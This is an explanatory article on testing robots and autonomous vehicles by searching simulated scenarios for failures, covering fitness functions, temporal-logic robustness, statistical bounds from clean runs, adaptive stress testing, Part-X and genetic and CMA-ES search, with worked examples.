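# Testing robots by searching for the cases in which they fail

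## What destructive testing by search is and where it came from

Destructive testing by search uses an algorithm to look for situations in which a robot fails. The algorithm proposes a situation, runs the robot in it (usually in simulation), measures how close the robot came to an accident, and uses that measurement to propose a more dangerous situation. It repeats this until the robot collides, falls or breaks some other safety requirement, or until the testing time runs out. If the search succeeds, engineers have a failure they can replay and analyze.

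The idea resembles an older practice in materials engineering. According to *What is Destructive Testing?*, a guide from the British engineering research organisation TWI, destructive tests run until the specimen fails, and engineers use them to characterise materials, check fabrication and investigate failures. In a tensile test, a machine pulls on a sample under controlled tension until it breaks. TWI's *What is Tensile Testing?* explains that this measures properties including the material's ultimate strength and how far it stretches before breaking. Fatigue and stress corrosion leave different marks on a fracture surface, so engineers can often work out the cause of a break by examining it.

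Destructive testing of a robot also involves loading it until it fails and studying the failure, but the loading is harder to arrange. A tensile machine increases a single load, whereas the load on a robot is a whole situation, including where the boxes stand, when somebody walks past and which sensor drops out. No single variable can be turned up to make the situation steadily worse, and a more crowded corridor may even be safer if the robot slows down in crowds. The tester therefore has to search for the situations in which the robot fails. On the other hand, a simulated robot costs almost nothing to break, and the tester can rerun the same crash with one detail changed, which isn't possible with a steel bar.

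### The test loop

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second down the middle of a corridor two metres wide. Ten metres along, a pedestrian who had been hidden by a doorway steps out and walks straight across to the door opposite. The robot brakes 0.8 seconds after the pedestrian appears, then needs half a metre to stop. For simplicity, both are discs half a metre wide.

The system under test is the robot's control software. A scenario is one test situation, written as a list of parameters or events. Here the search can change only the pedestrian's walking speed and how long after the robot starts the pedestrian steps out.

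The loop begins with a few scenarios, which the tester picks by hand or draws at random. The simulator runs each one to the end and records where the robot and the pedestrian were at every instant. An oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, is then applied to the record. In the corridor, any contact is a failure.

A bare pass or fail gives the search very little to work with, since nearly every early run passes. So the loop also needs a fitness function, a number for how close the run came to failure. In the corridor it is the smallest gap between the two bodies at any time during the run, and the search wants it small. The search keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps, alters them a little, and runs the altered ones. Two rounds might go like this:

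| Round | Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Steps out at (s) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0 (collision) |

All three runs in the first round passed, but they already point to a later start. The second round begins with the two closest calls and finds a collision. It also shows that at 8.6 seconds a walking pedestrian gets hit while a running one gets clear, which a tester might not have guessed.

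*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the same loop mathematically. A scenario *x* produces a run *f*(*x*), and falsification is the search for a counterexample, which is an *x* whose run violates the safety requirement ψ. To guide the search, the tester designs a cost function *c* and a threshold ε so that *c*(*x*) ≥ ε exactly when the run satisfies ψ. The search then looks for an *x* that brings *c*(*x*) below ε. For collisions, the survey gives the distance at closest approach as a common choice of *c*, and the corridor example uses a version of it.

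The search treats the robot as a black box, running it without inspecting the inside of *f*, so the method works on control software too large or too opaque for mathematical proof. The requirement being tested must be one that a single recorded run can refute. Safety properties, which are requirements that some bad event will not happen, meet this condition. "The robot eventually reaches the ward" does not, because a robot that has not arrived when the recording ends might still arrive later. Testers solve this by adding a deadline.

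The choice of oracle matters because a robot that never left its charging station would pass the corridor test every time. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. Their search starts from hand-made seed scenarios, such as narrow corridors and doorways, then moves and resizes the obstacles to reduce the robot's smallest distance to them. To keep a robot from passing by standing still, they count a run as a success only if the robot reaches its goal in time without a collision. The software sorts other runs into categories, including timeouts and "safety-stops", in which a protective function halts the robot critically close to an obstacle.

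### Failures of the whole run

A global safety failure, such as a fall or a collision, violates a safety requirement set for the whole run of the robot and its surroundings. A wrong output from one component is not in itself a global safety failure, and may do no harm. Corso and colleagues point out that safety requirements generally cover the system and its environment together. For example, whether a vehicle meets the requirement "do not hit a pedestrian" depends on both the vehicle and the pedestrian, so the tester has to examine them together.

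The collision in the table shows why this matters. Suppose the robot's designers specified that the detector must report a person within 0.5 seconds of their coming into view, the planner must order a stop within 0.3 seconds of the report, and the brakes must stop the robot from full speed within half a metre. In the failing run, every component meets its specification, but the pedestrian steps out when the centre of the robot is 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian's path. The robot covers 0.8 metres before the brakes come on, and about a tenth of a second later it hits the pedestrian while still moving at nearly 0.9 metres per second. An engineer who tested each component separately would have passed all three. The specifications didn't limit how fast the robot may drive past a doorway it cannot see into.

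Accidents of this kind are well known outside robotics. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that traditional safety tools assume components fail, while a growing share of losses comes from interactions among components that all work as designed. Software does not wear out. Leveson writes that it causes losses when it does what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system, usually because the requirements were incomplete or wrong. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system that emerges from these interactions. *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (2017) likewise observes that an autonomous vehicle can fail its mission while every subsystem meets its requirements and reports no fault, especially when the vehicle has to choose between mutually exclusive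 objectives.

The word "global" describes the requirement that the robot violated, not the cause of the violation. If an ordinary component failure, such as a snapped brake cable, causes the corridor robot to hit someone, that is also a global safety failure.

Leveson argues that engineers should build safety constraints into a design from the start, because a finished system of this complexity is very difficult to check and expensive to change. Search-based testing happens late, on a system that already runs. It also finds only violations of stated requirements, so the oracle will pass any outcome that nobody thought to forbid.

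### Early history

Engineers were running this loop on simulated vehicles by the early 1990s. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) ran an autonomous vehicle's control software in a simulator and subjected it to combinations of faults. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new test cases from the most successful earlier ones, picked the combinations. It searched for a minimal set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance and a maximal set that the vehicle tolerates without significant loss. "Minimal" refers to which faults are in the set, and a genetic algorithm cannot guarantee that no smaller set exists.

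A minimal failing set and a maximal tolerated set settle more combinations together than either does alone. Suppose the delivery robot can have four faults: a laser scanner that drops readings, a dim camera, a worn wheel sensor and a slow radio link. That makes 16 combinations, counting the one with no faults. Assume that adding a fault never helps. If the search finds that scanner and camera together are a minimal failing set, the four combinations that contain both must fail, and the robot must pass with either fault alone or with none. That settles 7 of the 16. If the search also finds that scanner, wheel sensor and radio together are a maximal tolerated set, the eight combinations drawn from those three faults must pass, and all four faults together must fail. That result settles 9 by itself. Three combinations are settled by both results, so together they settle 13.

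Together, the two results settle 13 combinations. They also help narrow down the cause of the failure. From the failing set alone, an engineer might suspect that the robot can't cope with a faulty scanner plus any second fault. The tolerated set rules this out, since the robot copes with the scanner fault and two others, and makes the loss of scanner and camera together a more likely cause. The assumption that extra faults never help the robot matters, though. Faults can mask each other (a slow wheel may give a slow detector time to catch up), and then the engineer has to run the remaining combinations.

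A year later the US Navy's aircraft test centre at Patuxent River ran into practical problems with the method. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, Davies, McMaster and Stark wanted to run a genetic algorithm "in reverse", to produce the hardest cases for a system instead of the best design. Their trial problem was to find a flight path for a hostile interceptor that would exploit the weaknesses of a fighter escort. The first fitness function measured only distance, and the search converged quickly on impossible paths, some with negative altitude. With realistic limits added, the search used up its time finding paths that approached the target at all, and did not locate the narrow cone of positions from which an attack was lethal. Davies and colleagues concluded that testers should use a scenario format that excludes impossible cases, so that the search doesn't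 spend time generating and penalising them.

The most detailed early record comes from work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds planetary spacecraft. *Evolutionary Computation for the Identification of Emergent Behavior in Autonomous Systems* (Terrile and Guillaume, 2009), part of that work, covers rovers and aircraft whose controllers choose among more trajectories than anyone can test. Terrile and Guillaume clustered the solutions from an evolutionary search to isolate groups with unexpected behaviour, good or bad.

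Other JPL engineers used search to test the fault protection on Dawn, a spacecraft on its way to the asteroids Vesta and Ceres. Fault protection is the software that responds when something on board breaks. Dawn was convenient because its engineers had already cut the possible tests down to a manageable set and run all of them, so the worst cases were known and it was possible to measure how quickly a search found them. In *Application of genetic algorithm for flight system verification and validation*, Sacco, Barltrop and colleagues (2009) reported that their genetic algorithm beat random search at finding the worst cases while looking at only 6% of the possible tests. In *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, Barltrop, Clement and colleagues repeated such a search 1,000 times on the stored results. The algorithm did no better than chance for the first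 15 tests, which it picks at random, but did better after that. This is good evidence that a search finds known bad cases sooner, at least in a space that experts have already narrowed. It cannot show that a search finds failures the experts missed, because they had already run every test in that space.

The team needed new tests for that, and ran them on a framework they named Nemesis. Barltrop, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Nemesis Autonomous Test System*, describe it as a "war game" between a system and its nemesis. A Dawn scenario combined a mission phase with a fault to inject, and later versions added conditions such as the battery's charge. The fitness function was a weighted sum of warning signs, such as the spacecraft overrunning its resources, and the engineers set the weights by hand. Each test took about two hours on the real testbed, so a planning program first rejected impossible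 scenarios within tens of seconds. Identical tests sometimes gave different results, and the team reran the suspicious ones.

Barltrop and colleagues had hoped for at least 1,000 scenarios over three months, but a bug in the testbed kept ending runs at random, and they got 94 in two weeks. To see which features of a scenario mattered, they compared how often the search had picked each feature with how often chance would have. Three apparent kinds of flaw stood out. The first was a bug in the team's own script for scoring the radio downlink, and the second was a script that checked too strictly whether the spacecraft pointed at the sun. In the third, the spacecraft set up its hardware in ways the operating rules class as risky, or left out required steps. Only this third kind might have been a problem in Dawn itself, and the engineers were still investigating it when the team reported the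 work. The team took the scripting errors as proof that the method finds flaws, which is only half right. The search did find whatever raised the score, but a tester who trusted the score would have tried to fix faults the spacecraft didn't have.

Later work has kept the 1993 pairing of failure and tolerance. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the vehicle's behaviour, and returns pairs of scenarios from either side. In one of the simpler examples, only an obstacle's position varies, and the result shows where moving it slightly turns a completed mission into a failed one. US naval test facilities used the resulting tool on unmanned underwater vehicles. In *Autonomica*, Elaasar, Havelund and colleagues (2024) at JPL plan for both "failure testing", which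 looks for cases that fail, and "robustness testing", which looks for whole regions of parameters without failures.

Many robots in recent experiments run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a network usually has no separate detector or planner with its own specification, so a tester can check little except the run as a whole. The scenario also grows to include the wording of the instruction and the lighting on the table, both of which a search can change.

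## What a found failure proves, and what finding none proves

How much a search proves depends on the claim being tested, whether or not the search finds a failure. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in their survey. As before, *x* is a scenario, *f*(*x*) is the run it produces, and ψ is the safety requirement, so *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ means that the run violates the requirement.

| Task | Formula | Answer for the corridor robot |
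|---|---|---|
| Falsification | find an *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ | one walking speed and start time that end in a collision |
| Most likely failure | maximise *p*(*x*) over all *x* with *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ | the colliding combination that real pedestrians are most likely to produce |
| Failure probability | *P*(fail) = E[1{*f*(*x*) ∉ ψ}] | the share of real crossings that end in a collision |

Here *p*(*x*) is a model that engineers build, from data or expert judgement, of how likely each scenario is when the robot is in use. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes, and E is the average over scenarios drawn from *p*.

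Falsification, the search for any failure, is the easiest of these tasks to set up because it doesn't need a model of how likely each scenario is. But the failure it finds may be unrealistic, such as one where a pedestrian crosses at a speed nobody walks at. Searching for the most likely failure makes such results less common. The probability of failure matters most for certification, because many systems can't be designed to avoid every failure, so certifiers need to know how often failures happen.

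### Turning a requirement into a signed number

The corridor search used the smallest gap between robot and pedestrian as its fitness function. Most requirements are more complicated than avoiding contact, and testers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals change over time. Testers start with inequalities such as *d* ≥ 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person, and combine them using "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "always" and "eventually".

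Every such formula has a robustness, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. The size of the number is the margin. The rules for computing it are short:

- For *d* ≥ 0.5, the margin at each instant is *d* − 0.5.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

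So "always stay 0.5 m from people" has the robustness min(*d*(*t*) − 0.5) over all times *t*. Suppose the robot must also come within 0.3 m of the ward door at some point in the first five seconds. A short run might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (m) | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Margin (distance − 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | **0.2** | 0.7 | 1.9 |
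| Distance to door (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Margin (0.3 − distance) | −3.7 | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −0.6 | **0.1** |

The smallest margin to the person is 0.2 and the largest margin at the door is 0.1, so the two requirements together have robustness 0.1 and the robot passes. If the person had been only 0.4 m away at three seconds, the robustness would be −0.1 and the run would be a counterexample. (The simulator has to record distances often enough, since a closer approach between two readings would not show up.)

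The robustness can mislead a search. In the run above, the door sets the robustness, so moving the person a few centimetres closer doesn't change it, even though the move brings the run closer to a failure. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. One of their example requirements is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. For two aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 10 feet apart vertically, the margin is the larger of 1,500 and −90. The search therefore receives 1,500, which doesn't reflect the vertical distance, although that is already below the 100-foot limit. Rescaling the variables helps if the tester knows their ranges.

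Falsification also requires someone to write the formula first. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) describes an approach that doesn't need one.

### One counterexample against any number of passes

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that the delivery robot never comes within 0.5 m of anyone in its corridor, however many runs have passed. A counterexample is valid if the scenario lies within the conditions the robot is meant for, the requirement matches what its writers intended, and the simulator did not cause the failure. The same counterexample is much weaker evidence against the claim that the robot comes too close on fewer than one trip in a million, because it shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen. The tester still has to find that out.

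A search that finds no failures does not prove that the robot never fails. Suppose a robot passes all 10,000 scenarios that a search runs. A second robot could behave identically in those scenarios but drive into a pedestrian in another. The search would run the same scenarios on the second robot and get the same results, so its output could not distinguish a safe robot from this unsafe one.

Searches also miss existing failures in practice. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) includes tests on simulated models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter. The researchers deliberately chose requirements for which a standard search found a violation in 55% to 90% of 1,000 attempts. The other 10% to 45% of attempts found nothing, although a violation existed. Because of how the requirements were chosen, these rates don't indicate how often searches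 miss failures in general. Still, a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system meets a requirement, even when violations are fairly easy to find.

Passing runs can prove that a system never fails only if the tester also assumes something about the system. Suppose an engineer could show that each second of delay in the pedestrian's start changes the robustness by at most 2 metres. A run with a robustness of 0.4 metres would then show that the robot also passes at every start time within 0.2 seconds of the one tested, and 25 such runs could cover a range of ten seconds. With six parameters and 25 values for each, the tester would need about 244 million runs. The assumption is also often false, because a planner that switches from passing on the left to passing on the right can change the outcome abruptly. Formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, but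 usually only for smaller systems.

### What clean random runs establish

A tester who gives up "never" and settles for "rarely" can get a real guarantee from random testing. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *N* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. To get a 95% upper bound on *p* after 1,000 clean runs, the tester finds the *p* at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

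(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.003.

At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure rule out a failure probability above about 0.3%. For *N* such runs the bound is close to 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely gives nearly the same bound. The survey also gives Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general but much looser here, with a bound of about 4.3% for the same 1,000 runs.

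The same equation shows how many runs a tester needs to see a rare failure. If the robot fails once in 100,000 runs, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires (1 − 0.00001)^*N* = 0.05, which gives an *N* of about 300,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar case, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The median version fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the humanoid's entire training had taken. A developer who ran fewer episodes could easily have concluded that it never fell.

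Tests on real roads need to be much longer. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's medallion taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that a driverless car is at least as safe takes about three times that distance, some 400 million miles, without a critical crash. Koopman and Wagner call such test lengths optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that crashes occur independently.

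Those assumptions apply to robots too. The 0.3% bound holds only for the mix of scenarios the tester sampled from, so if the random pedestrians in the simulator never run, the bound doesn't cover running pedestrians. It also applies only to the version of the software that was tested.

### Why the bound fails for runs that a search chose

The 0.3% figure has no meaning if the 1,000 clean runs came from a search instead of random sampling. The calculation multiplied 1 − *p* by itself 1,000 times, which is correct only if every run has the same chance of failing regardless of the earlier results. In a search, the earlier results determine which scenario comes next, and dangerous scenarios come up far more often than they would in use.

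When a search finds no failures, its runs can be stronger or weaker evidence of safety than the same number of random runs. If the fitness function guides the search well, 1,000 clean runs near the danger zone may be far better evidence than 1,000 random ones. If the search gets stuck on scenarios where the pedestrian steps out too early to be hit, most of the 1,000 runs are near-copies of each other and are hardly better evidence than a few runs. The tester usually can't tell which of these happened.

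Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, where a program is fed huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Many fuzzers work like the searches described here, keeping the inputs that reached new parts of the code and altering them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied how well testers can estimate the risk that remains after a campaign finds no errors. When a fuzzer adapts in this way, its chance of hitting a particular error rises as the campaign goes on, which they call "adaptive bias". As a result, estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk, and an engineer who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too early.

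Böhme and colleagues propose bounding the risk by the chance that the next input reaches new code, using estimators that account for the bias. *STADS* (2018) introduced this kind of bound by treating each new path through a program like a new species in an ecological survey. The bound works poorly for a robot that runs on a neural network, because the network executes much the same code in every scenario.

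A tester can still estimate a failure probability from deliberately dangerous scenarios if they come from a known distribution *q*. The method is importance sampling. Each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which corrects for how much too often the tester drew that scenario:

estimate of *P*(fail) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the failing runs.

For example, suppose a certain kind of crossing happens once in 10,000 trips and always ends in a collision, and the tester uses it in half of all test runs. Each failure then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. With 500 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of 50%.

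Uesato and colleagues chose *q* with a network that predicts which starting positions make the humanoid fall. Since the finished humanoid almost never fell, they trained the predictor on earlier, clumsier versions of it. For a 95% chance of estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three, this method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed about 510,000. The method assumes that the finished humanoid fails in ways related to how the earlier versions failed. If the predictor gives a low score to some kind of failure, the tester rarely samples it and the estimate will usually be too low. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If no run fails, the formula gives an estimate of zero, which is not an upper bound on the failure probability.

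### Adaptive stress testing

In many settings, a search can always produce an accident if it makes conditions hostile enough. It can make an oncoming car swerve into the robot's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to argue that testers should look for the most likely failures rather than just any failure.

The method builds the scenario one time step at a time. At each step, an algorithm picks a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. The simulator moves forward and returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state, *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ). The algorithm searches for the run with the largest product of these probabilities among those that end in a failure.

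The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise a sum of rewards. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the reward at each step is log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ). A run that ends in a failure also earns a fixed bonus *R*, while a run that ends without one loses points equal to its miss distance, which is how far it stayed from failing.

The disturbance probabilities in Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, can serve for an example. A self-driving car turns left into a road with other traffic. In every step of 0.18 seconds, another car carries on normally with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01, or speeds up sharply with probability 0.001 (the rest goes to braking and signalling). Suppose the search has tried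 these three ten-step runs:

| Run | Probability | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp speed-up, collision | 0.001 × 0.976⁹ ≈ 0.0008 | −7.1 |
| Two moderate speed-ups, collision | 0.01² × 0.976⁸ ≈ 0.00008 | −9.4 |
| No disturbance, misses by 3 m | 0.976¹⁰ ≈ 0.78 | −0.2 |

The collision with one sharp speed-up is about ten times as likely as the one with two moderate speed-ups, so adaptive stress testing scores it higher. The uneventful run scores −3.2, including a 3-point penalty for its miss distance. If the bonus *R* were zero, that score would beat both collisions, and the algorithm would learn to produce uneventful runs. With a bonus of 100, both collisions score far higher than the uneventful run.

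Even a large bonus for finding a failure doesn't help if the algorithm never finds one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that rewards for likely disturbances can teach an algorithm to choose only those, so it may never find a failure. Rewarding smaller miss distances counteracts this by steering the search towards dangerous situations, but a suitable distance isn't always easy to define.

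The ranking also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no traffic data for their model and just assumed that larger disturbances were rarer. If the probability of moderate speed-ups were 0.05 instead of 0.01, and that of normal driving were correspondingly lower, the collision with two moderate speed-ups would become the more likely one, by a factor of nearly three.

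Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They had the prototype only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search controlled the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The search found a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally, in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot started climbing when already below the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues write that in the other 82 encounters, a collision may have been unreachable or the search may have missed it.

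The 18 near-collisions don't show that ACAS X was less safe than TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. In tests on large sets of simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a 17% to 54% lower probability of near-collision than TCAS. The stress test gave the developers a description of how the remaining failures happen. Lee and colleagues also ran both systems side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, which is a more direct way to look for new weaknesses.

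According to Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the most likely failure is useful as a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. This limits the probability of each failure individually, but puts little limit on their total probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and there are a million others almost as likely, the robot fails about once in a thousand runs. The bound also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a local maximum instead.

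### Part-X and its assumptions

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, address the question that ordinary falsification leaves open, namely what a tester may conclude when the budget runs out without a violation. Their algorithm tries to map the failure regions, meaning sets of neighbouring scenarios that fail in the same way, and to estimate how much of the scenario space they fill. It works as follows:

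1. It treats the whole scenario space as one box, runs some tests in it and computes their robustness.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested scenarios and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested ones.
3. If even a pessimistic prediction is above zero everywhere in the box, it labels the box as satisfying the requirement. If even an optimistic prediction is below zero everywhere, it labels the box as violating. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the process on the parts.
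4. It continues to test labelled boxes, especially where the model gives failure a higher probability, and withdraws a label that new results contradict.

The result is a map of boxes and an estimate of the share of the space in which the robot fails. This share equals the failure probability only if all scenarios in the space are equally likely.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simplified model of an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system. The aircraft had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds, and the search could vary its initial roll, pitch and yaw. With a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, all 50 repetitions of the search found violations. An estimated 0.07% or so of the starting orientations led to failure, in line with random sampling.

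At 2,338.4 feet, the system barely failed. Random sampling found no violation in 250,000 runs. Four of the 50 Part-X repetitions found one, and the other 46 found none in up to 5,000 runs each. By the 3/*N* rule, 250,000 runs without a failure bound the failing share at about 1.2 in 100,000. That bound may well have been correct even though failures existed.

At 2,338.5 feet, no repetition found a violation. The estimated failing share fell only from 3.3 to 3.1 in a million, and both confidence intervals included zero. This close to the limit, the estimate seems to reflect mostly uncertainty in the fitted model, and it could not show whether failures were rare or absent. Pedrielli and colleagues treat such a result as inconclusive. The engineer can accept the remaining risk or run more tests in the boxes where failure looks most likely.

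The guarantees are theorems that limit how much of the space the algorithm mislabels. For a single box with *n* tests, the mislabelled share is, with probability at least 1 − α, at most

(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1) / *n*,

where *P* is a probability that comes from the fitted model. With *P* = 0.5 and α = 0.05, this gives about 14% for 100 tests and 1.9% for 1,000. The guarantee for the whole space combines these limits over all boxes.

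The theorems assume that the scenario space is closed and bounded, and that the robustness is bounded and smooth within each of several pieces. The robustness can jump suddenly between pieces, which suits a robot that switches between manoeuvres. The theorems also assume that the initial tests in each box produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check on how well it predicts results left out of the fitting. These conditions are fairly mild, although a tester can't confirm the smoothness of a black-box system.

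A more doubtful assumption is that the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how quickly robustness varies from one scenario to the next, are known in advance. In practice testers have to estimate them from the same runs. If the estimated settings imply that robustness varies slowly, the model can assign little uncertainty to a box that contains a narrow failing strip that no test has hit.

The formula for a single box comes from learning theory, where such results normally require randomly drawn samples, but Part-X picks many of its samples where it predicts low robustness. The proofs also treat the boxes as independent, although the algorithm uses earlier results to choose where to split and test next. The objection to applying random-testing bounds to a search therefore partly applies here too.

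The theorems cover only deterministic systems, in which the same scenario always produces the same run. The testbed for the Dawn spacecraft was not deterministic, and physical robots generally aren't either. Pedrielli and colleagues leave systems with randomness for later work.

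## How search algorithms evolve failing cases

In the corridor example, the search kept the scenarios that came closest to failure, altered them slightly and ran them again. Search algorithms differ in how they alter scenarios and which ones they keep, and both choices affect which failures they find.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios and breeds each new generation from the better ones. Suppose the corridor search currently holds these four, all of which passed:

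| Scenario | Pedestrian's speed (m/s) | Steps out at (s) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.2 |

One generation then goes like this:

1. Selection: the algorithm draws two scenarios at random and makes the one with the smaller gap a parent. Suppose it draws A and B, so B wins, and then C and D, so D wins.
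2. Crossover: the parents swap values. Child E gets D's speed and B's start time (0.5 m/s, 8.1 s), and child F gets B's speed and D's start time (1.2 m/s, 8.0 s).
3. Mutation: with some fixed probability, the algorithm changes a value at random. Here it delays E's start to 8.4 s and leaves F alone.
4. Survival: the simulator runs both children. E ends in a collision and F misses by 0.5 m. The algorithm pools parents and children and keeps the best four, which are E, D, B and F.

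Without the mutation, E would have missed by 0.1 m. Repeating these steps until the testing time runs out is already a usable genetic algorithm. The random draws let weaker scenarios breed now and then (C would have beaten A), which keeps some variety in the population.

Realistic scenarios have many more values, but the steps stay the same. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes AmbieGen, a tool that evolves rooms for a wheeled robot to cross. AmbieGen divides a room of 50 by 50 metres into 50 strips and puts one wall in each, so a scenario is a list of 50 walls, each with an orientation, a length and a position. Crossover cuts two lists at the same strip and swaps everything after the cut. Mutation changes one value, exchanges the values of two strips or shuffles several.

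The search scored 20,000 rooms. Simulating the robot in one room can take minutes, and at two minutes each the search would have taken nearly four weeks. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore scored each room by the length of the route that a standard path planner finds through it, which took about 45 minutes in total, and simulated the robot only in the rooms the search produced. A long route usually has more turns and gives the robot more chances to fail, but the robot may still complete it. The search would drop a room with a short route through a gap the robot can't quite get through, because that room would score poorly.

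### CMA-ES

The mutations above take no account of which changes worked before. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns this as it goes. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that some falsification tools use it without modification. Instead of a population, it keeps a Gaussian distribution over the scenario parameters, which can be pictured as a cloud with a centre *m*, an overall step size σ and a shape given by a covariance matrix *C*. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the full algorithm. Slightly simplified, each generation does the following:

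1. Draw λ scenarios from the cloud, run them and rank them by fitness. The default is λ = 4 + 3 ln *n* for *n* parameters, with the logarithm term rounded down. That gives 6 scenarios for the two corridor parameters and 13 for 25 parameters.
2. Move *m* to a weighted average of the better half. With six scenarios, the best three get weights *w* of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08.
3. Reshape the cloud so that steps like the successful ones become more likely: *C* ← (1 − *c*)*C* + *c* Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*y*ᵢᵀ. Here *y*ᵢ is the step from the old centre to the *i*-th best scenario, divided by σ, and *c* is a small learning rate.
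4. Increase σ if the centre has kept moving in the same direction, and reduce it if recent moves cancelled out.

Suppose the cloud is centred on a pedestrian who walks at 1.0 m/s and steps out at 7.6 s. The best three of six scenarios, in order, are (0.8, 8.0), (1.1, 7.9) and (0.9, 7.7). Their weighted average moves the centre to about (0.9, 7.9). The best scenario combined a slower pedestrian with a later start, so the cloud also tilts to make that combination more likely in the next six scenarios. This helps when parameters interact, as they do in the corridor, where the most dangerous start time depends on the walking speed.

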